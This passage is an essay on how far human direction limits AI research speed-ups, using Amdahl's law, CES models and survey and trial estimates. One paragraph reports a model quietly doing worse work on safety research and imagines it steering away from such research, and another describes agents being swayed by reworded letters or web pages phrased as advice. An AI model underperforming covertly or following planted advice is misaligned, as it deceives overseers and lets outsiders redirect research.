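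Even if agents had excellent taste, there would be other reasons for scientists to help direct them. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. One of its main findings is that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how they carry them out. A scientist who publishes a result is responsible for it, whoever did the work. Scientists who study patients also have to protect their privacy, so if an agent opened confidential files without permission, the research would be unacceptable even if the answer was right.

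Some of the scientists also worried about their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited the use of AI while learning skills to teach to future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person responsible has learned nothing from it. These concerns also apply to choosing problems. Doctoral students who have never chosen a bad project and worked on it long enough to learn why it was bad may later be poor judges of an agent's proposals.

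Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of concerns scientists have, but not how common they are. Ai2 found the interviewees through its earlier survey work, and scientists who agree to talk about responsible AI may care more about it than their colleagues. The interviewees also expressed some excitement about faster progress, along with fear for the future of human scientists.

Safety is a stronger reason for humans to choose the problems in research on AI itself, because an agent that chooses the experiments also influences the next models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If a model with similar reservations about such research also chose the projects, it could avoid that research entirely, and people might mistake its choices for ordinary differences in taste.

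Outsiders can influence an agent's choices too. When Averroes Labs changed only the title of its letter, the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the advice rose from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. The letter was well-meant, but someone else could write one to steer agents away from research that would embarrass a company. Fantl reports that agents tended to ignore web pages that gave them orders and were much more open to advice, so a misleading page might work best if it were phrased as polite advice.

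In long projects without a fixed goal, an early mistake can also spread. If an agent divides a question into five lines of work, and each of those into five more, one wrong assumption at the start can spoil all 25. A person can catch the mistake more easily by reviewing the first division, which is a single decision, than by untangling 25 results at the end. Human-guided agentic research, a proposed field of study, would develop ways for people to find and correct such mistakes while the agents are working.

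An agent that departs from its instructions may also have found something better, and a person who makes it follow them again could prevent a discovery. If agents had good taste and reliably kept to people's aims, much of this guidance would be unnecessary. Guiding agents also takes time, so a company that keeps people involved may fall behind one that does not.

People can keep some control without choosing every project. An agent could propose 20 projects with a short reason for each, and a scientist could cross out the unacceptable ones in half an hour and let the agent start on the rest. Reviewing the list takes far less time than thinking of 20 projects, but it protects people's aims only if the scientist reads carefully. The software reviewers approved more and more changes without comment, which suggests that people read less carefully as the lists get longer.

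## What a limit on human direction does to estimates of research speed-up

A scientist who needs half an hour to approve a list of projects still needs that half hour if the agents then work a thousand times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much such slow steps matter. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

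Suppose a project used to take one person 1,000 hours, of which 50 went into direction (choosing the problem and guiding the work), so h = 0.05. If agents do the other 950 hours ten times faster, the project takes 50 + 95 = 145 hours, a speed-up of 6.9. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below 50 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h = 20. If checking the result takes another 50 hours of human time, h rises to 0.10 and the limit falls to 10.

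| Speed of the agents' part | Speed-up with 50 hours of direction | Speed-up with 50 more hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 times faster | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| Infinitely fast | 20 | 10 |

The extra checking reduces the speed-up by about a quarter when agents are ten times faster, and by almost half when they are 100 times faster. Saving an hour of human time therefore becomes more valuable as agents improve.

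The formula describes a single project. In the 145-hour version, the person is busy for only 50 hours and could direct other projects in the meantime, as in the fan-out formula. Three projects would take about 150 hours together, compared with 3,000 hours before. Each project finishes less than seven times faster, but the person's total output is 20 times higher.

The value of h can also change. A model that needed only 25 hours of direction would raise the limit from 20 to 40, so better models help even when people are the bottleneck. Nobody has measured h for research in general. Anthropic's single-digit share for setting research directions would put the limit at 20 if the share is 5% and at about 11 if it is 9%. Including steering and checking would lower the limit further.

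METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same law to forecast AI research. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of the work but never all of it. Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the speed of research. Going from 98% to 99% automation also doubles the maximum speed-up, from 50 times to 100 times, because it halves the work left for people. Forecasts of very large speed-ups therefore depend mostly on the last few percent of the work, which may well include choosing research directions.

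### Faster agents on a small part of the work

Agents can greatly speed up the work they are used for but speed up research as a whole only slightly. If agents work ten times faster than people but do only a tenth of the work, the overall speed-up depends on how their part fits together with the rest.

If the parts are independent projects, their results add up. An institute with ten research groups that each produce one result a year gets ten results. If one group starts using agents and produces ten a year, the total rises to 19:

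output = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as much

If the parts are successive stages of one project, the slow stages still take as long as before. A study with ten stages of one month each takes ten months. Shortening one stage to a tenth of a month brings the total down to 9.1 months:

speed-up = 1 / (0.9 + 0.1 / 10) ≈ 1.1

The two cases also call for different improvements:

| Change | Independent projects | Stages of one project |
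|---|---|---|
| Agents 10 times faster on a tenth of the work | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Agents 20 times faster on a tenth of the work | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Agents 10 times faster on a fifth of the work | 2.8 | 1.22 |

When research consists of independent projects, making agents twice as fast helps about as much as using them twice as widely. When research proceeds in stages, making agents faster adds almost nothing, but using them for a second stage more than doubles the gain. A biologist whose agent already analyzes data in an hour would benefit little from cutting that to half an hour, but might save weeks if the agent could also plan the next experiment.

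The time an agent saves its users is not enough to estimate its effect on a whole field, which also depends on how many people use it and for which parts of their work. Use can spread quickly, as it did among the social scientists that Anthropic surveyed.

Adding up independent projects also assumes that all results are equally valuable. Ten times as many theorems in combinatorics would raise the institute's total but would not help anyone waiting for a dementia drug. The institute's 19 results are worth 1.9 times as much as the original ten only if people care equally about all of them.

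### How easily agents can replace direction

Simple addition allows more of one thing to make up fully for less of another, while successive stages allow no such exchange. Economists describe the cases in between with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For research with agents it could look like this:

Y = [α × A^ρ + (1 − α) × D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

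Y is research output, A is the amount of work that agents do, and D is the amount of human direction. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much agent work matters compared with direction. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten for use as an exponent. When σ is large, a laboratory short of direction can compensate by running more agents. When σ is close to zero, extra agents add almost no output unless human direction also increases.

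Suppose both inputs matter equally (α = 0.5) and σ = 0.5. Then ρ = −1, and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/D)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. Ten times as much agent work raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount can raise it above 2. Somebody who then doubles the amount of direction raises that limit to 4. Whenever σ is below 1 and direction stays fixed, unlimited agent work gives a limited gain:

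greatest gain = [1 / (1 − α)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

But direction need not stay fixed, because agents free up people's time. Consider a scientist who used to spend half the week on direction and half on work that agents have now taken over. If the scientist spends the whole week on direction, D doubles, and so does the greatest possible gain:

| Elasticity σ | Greatest gain if direction stays fixed | Greatest gain if the freed time goes into direction |
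|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The 2 in the first row is Amdahl's limit for a project in which direction takes half the time. Amdahl's law therefore describes the case where agents cannot replace any human direction, but people can spend all the time they save on more direction.

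σ matters far more than the exact number of agents, and it can change. Agents that choose good problems and notice their own dead ends can do some of the directing, which would appear in the formula as a higher σ or as an addition to D. Either change raises the limit, and the limit disappears if agents can supply as much good direction as anyone wants.

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a paper also called *AI in Science*, use a model without such a limit. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four factors: productivity in generating questions, in generating ideas, in generating designs and in testing. Making any one factor ten times larger makes science ten times more productive, even if the others don't change. They still expect human judgment to remain indispensable for some tasks, and a decline in one factor reduces the overall gain. If design becomes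 ten times more productive but testing becomes half as productive, for instance because laboratories are overloaded, the overall gain is 10 × 0.5 = 5. The growing backlogs of untested hypotheses suggest that this model is too optimistic for laboratory science.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy. They use a CES function with many tasks instead of two inputs and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They then calculate how much total output would rise if machines performed some of the tasks with infinite productivity, and get the formula for the greatest gain with those tasks' share of current costs in place of α.

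| Tasks that machines perform with infinite productivity | Share of costs | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | up just under 1% |
| Half of all work that people are paid for | 33% | up about 19% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times as high |

The history of computers is some evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so abundant that more of it added little value without other inputs that remained scarce.

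In the model, machines gradually take over tasks in producing ideas as well as goods, and new ideas improve the machines, so growth leads to more growth. This feedback is slow as long as some tasks still need people. In a simulation that continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In another simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth accelerates without limit around 2060, provided machines can take over every task.

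*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link similar to human direction. Computers can invert matrices at enormous speed, but people must still decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". If Jones is right, science could have nearly infinite computing power and still advance only as fast as people make those decisions.

However, Jones and Tonetti base the elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines and workers replace each other across the economy, not in science specifically. Replacing a scientist's guidance with more trial runs may be much easier or much harder. In long research runs, extra trials can already replace some expertise.

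The last tasks to be automated matter even more. At an elasticity of 0.3, fully automating 99% of tasks would raise output about sevenfold, and 99.9% about 19-fold, while automating all of them removes the limit. Two economists could therefore use the same formula and elasticity but make very different forecasts if only one thinks people will always have to do the last 1%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts that weak links will remain after 2030 but expects most of them to be things like energy rather than human labor.

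### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to test whether gains shrink on the way to a finished product, because developers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

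| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects a developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

One would expect this pattern if people remain the bottleneck in the later stages. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort needed to turn it into something larger. At that value, even if seven-eighths of a stage depended on the AI's output, unlimited AI output could only double what the stage produces unless people also put in more effort.

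The contrast between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is a little unfair. The commit figure includes independent agents, but the release figure leaves them out because they could not publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%. A count of releases could also miss improvement, since a developer who publishes a new version every month might put three times as much into each one as before.

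If bigger releases were hiding a large benefit, one might expect people to use more software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. If users need longer, the limit is their attention, and better direction from developers would not remove it. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where agents might help more.

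Better models did raise the amount of coding. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. These people had already decided to use an agent, so new assignments alone probably don't explain the rise. Early users of an autocomplete tool whose model stayed the same showed no such rise. Capability therefore seems to have limited how much code developers wrote, while something else limited how much of it became finished software.

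### Estimates for AI research

Several groups have estimated how much agents speed up research at AI companies, which use them more than almost anyone else. The estimates range from a few percent to fourfold, largely because they measure different things.

Randomized trials measure how long people take to finish a given task. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The true figure is probably higher, according to METR's *Uplift update* (2026), because many programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason.

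Such trials include the time people spend steering the AI. But they fix the tasks in advance, so they cannot measure the benefit of giving agents work that nobody would otherwise have done, which is what the assignment version of the claim is about.

Surveys can include that benefit, but people often misjudge it. METR's *AI usage survey* (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they completed their tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the three questions about value. This difference would make sense if people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important. For example, a researcher might use an agent to make an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is a 40-fold speed-up, even if they could have done without the dashboard.

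The survey's figures may still be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know its earlier findings about such overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Kwa (2026), in *Anthropic researcher uplift*, starts from what people produced instead of what they believed. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. If coding and other work have an elasticity of 1, output per researcher rises by:

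8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The estimated speed-up hardly changes for any elasticity of substitution between coding and other work from 0.5 to 2. If coding cannot easily replace other work, researchers must have moved much of their time out of coding. For total coding output to have risen eightfold in the remaining hours, AI must have made each hour of coding well over eight times as productive. The time researchers moved also increases their other output.

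Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in code to argue against a strict bottleneck. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, researchers who stopped coding could at most double the other work and would need only twice as much code, but they wrote eight times as much. This is a good argument if researchers write only code that is worth their time. If they also write code because it has become fun, or build dashboards that nobody needs, the code could increase eightfold while the bottleneck remained.

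AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. METR's very uncertain estimate from 2025 is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the gain to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic itself said in April that the acceleration of its overall AI progress was well short of a doubling, and that it was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The two estimates can both be right, because AI progress also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

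speed-up of AI progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. Doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labor can replace computing power in research, using data on four AI companies. One version of their model suggested that it can, and another that it hardly can.

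The AI Futures Project estimates a twofold speed-up for coding alone, a compromise between the low figures from METR's trials and the roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in the spring. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts progress from today's assistance to the full automation of coding, and then to AI that far exceeds the best people at almost every kind of thinking, which would include directing research. The December 2025 version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, partly because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

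The estimates treat human direction very differently:

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Treatment of human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's later trial | Time per programming task | 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, probably more | Tasks fixed, steering time included |
| METR's survey | Value of one's own work | 1.4 to 2 times | People are free to choose other tasks |
| Kwa | Output per Anthropic researcher | About 2.5 times | No help from AI, but people can spend more time on it |
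| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall pace of its AI progress | Well short of 2 times | As it was in practice |
| AI Futures Project | Speed of coding | About 2 times | Not part of this figure, but automated later in the forecasts |
| METR's simple forecast | Research labor once AI does 99% of the work | Up to 100 times | Human share shrinks but never reaches zero |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because they measure different things. A programmer could finish each task 1.2 times faster and take on twice as much valuable work while their company's models improve only 1.5 times faster. The figures for existing agents come from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they are probably too low for the agents of December.

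For AI research, the treatment of direction also determines whether the gains build on one another, because better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. If direction stays fixed and agents cannot replace it, each new model adds less to the speed of research than the last, and the acceleration fades. If agents can direct the research too, the acceleration might continue. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which summarizes a paper written with seven other economists, lists several things that could stop it, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. The most uncertain part of its model is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

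### More papers and more progress

An estimate can also go wrong by counting papers. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may increase the number of papers while slowing down science. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they collect, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. They compare companies that help scientists write more papers to a government adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

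One explanation is that the bottleneck is other scientists' attention. When a field publishes more than anybody can read, scientists fall back on papers that are already well known, and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten of them important, and each scientist reads 100 at random. Each scientist then reads one important paper a year on average. If AI raises the total to 3,000 papers and the number of important ones to 20, that average falls to about 0.67, even though the field has made twice as many important discoveries.

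They also expect more errors. Scientists' software is often poor, and few reviewers look at it. Mistakes in using machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Researchers who build on a wrong result also waste their time.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the measures of progress are disputable. One measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources. By that measure, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not disruptive. A longer wait for Nobel Prizes could mean that committees have become slower, or that they have a backlog of deserving older discoveries.

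A stronger reply is that the essay dates from 2025 and much of its evidence comes from even older AI. Its examples of errors come mainly from statistical models that scientists misused, not from agents that can rerun an analysis and look for mistakes. The essay also predates the mathematical results of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is progress by almost any standard, and a proof checker has ruled out the kind of hidden mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

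This answers the argument about errors better than the one about attention, because more capable agents can write more papers but people have no more time to read them. Agents could also help with attention by finding the 20 important papers among the 3,000. In the example, a scientist whose agent picked the best 100 papers might read all 20 important ones instead of less than one on average. This depends on the agents' research taste, and agents that prefer familiar ideas could make the problem worse.

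Counting discoveries avoids some of the trouble with counting papers. *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. By August, people were finding security flaws much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the rate of improvements to algorithms and other optimizations had not changed dramatically. AI companies may also have made discoveries that they did not publish. A single speed-up figure for all of science would hide the differences between fields. The August figures for mathematics are probably out of date because of the autumn's results.

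### What each view predicts

Forecasts of research speed-up depend on whether direction or capability is the limit, most clearly if AI companies stopped improving their models for a year. If the limit is a lack of assignments, science could still speed up considerably. Suppose researchers had given agents 1,000 neglected questions the year before and solved 60, about the success rate of the Bolzano project. If they found another 2,000 such questions, they could solve 120 with the same model. Free access, a public list of problems or a grant for long runs could cause such a jump at any time.

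If capability is the limit, extra assignments during that year would achieve little. Given another year on the same budget, GPT-6 Astra would probably solve at most a few of the Erdős conjectures it has already failed to solve, while a better model might solve several within days. Progress would then jump when new models appear and slow down in between.

The forecasts also differ on how much science would lose if governments or companies slowed the development of new models. Science would lose little if the limit is how much work people assign to agents, because researchers have plenty left to do with existing ones. If capability is the limit, each month of delay postpones the results that only a better model can produce.

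Most fields would probably lose something in between, because output depends on the number of problems assigned multiplied by the success rate. Suppose that in one year researchers double the number of problems they assign and better models raise the success rate by half. Output then triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). If the better models were delayed, output would only double, and researchers would lose a third of that year's results. They could still get many of those results later, when the better models arrive.

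The loss would grow with the length of the delay. Researchers would gradually run out of problems that existing agents can solve, and no new models would arrive to reduce the direction each project needs. In the 1,000-hour project, the speed-up limit would stay at 10 if direction and checking still took 50 hours each, while a model that halved both would have raised it to 20. A short delay could therefore slow science only slightly, even if a permanent halt would slow it a great deal.

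AI agents may affect research inside AI companies differently from research elsewhere. In the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about how suddenly AI's effects would arrive. Narayanan expected them to spread gradually, because agents must learn from real work in real organizations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Cotra worried that AI companies would use AI mainly to develop better AI, so the rest of the world would notice little until the systems were very powerful. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if AI took on the role of a team leader inside these companies. Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its AI research is a step in that direction, although people still choose what to study.

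If agents come to direct AI research as well as carry it out, the effects of a delay could compound. A model that arrives a year late would also start work on its successor a year late, and science would wait longer for every later model. If people still have to direct the research, each new model speeds up the next one less, and a year's delay is more likely to set science back by about a year. Some people want a delay because models that speed up their successors would also leave people less time to find out whether each new model is safe.
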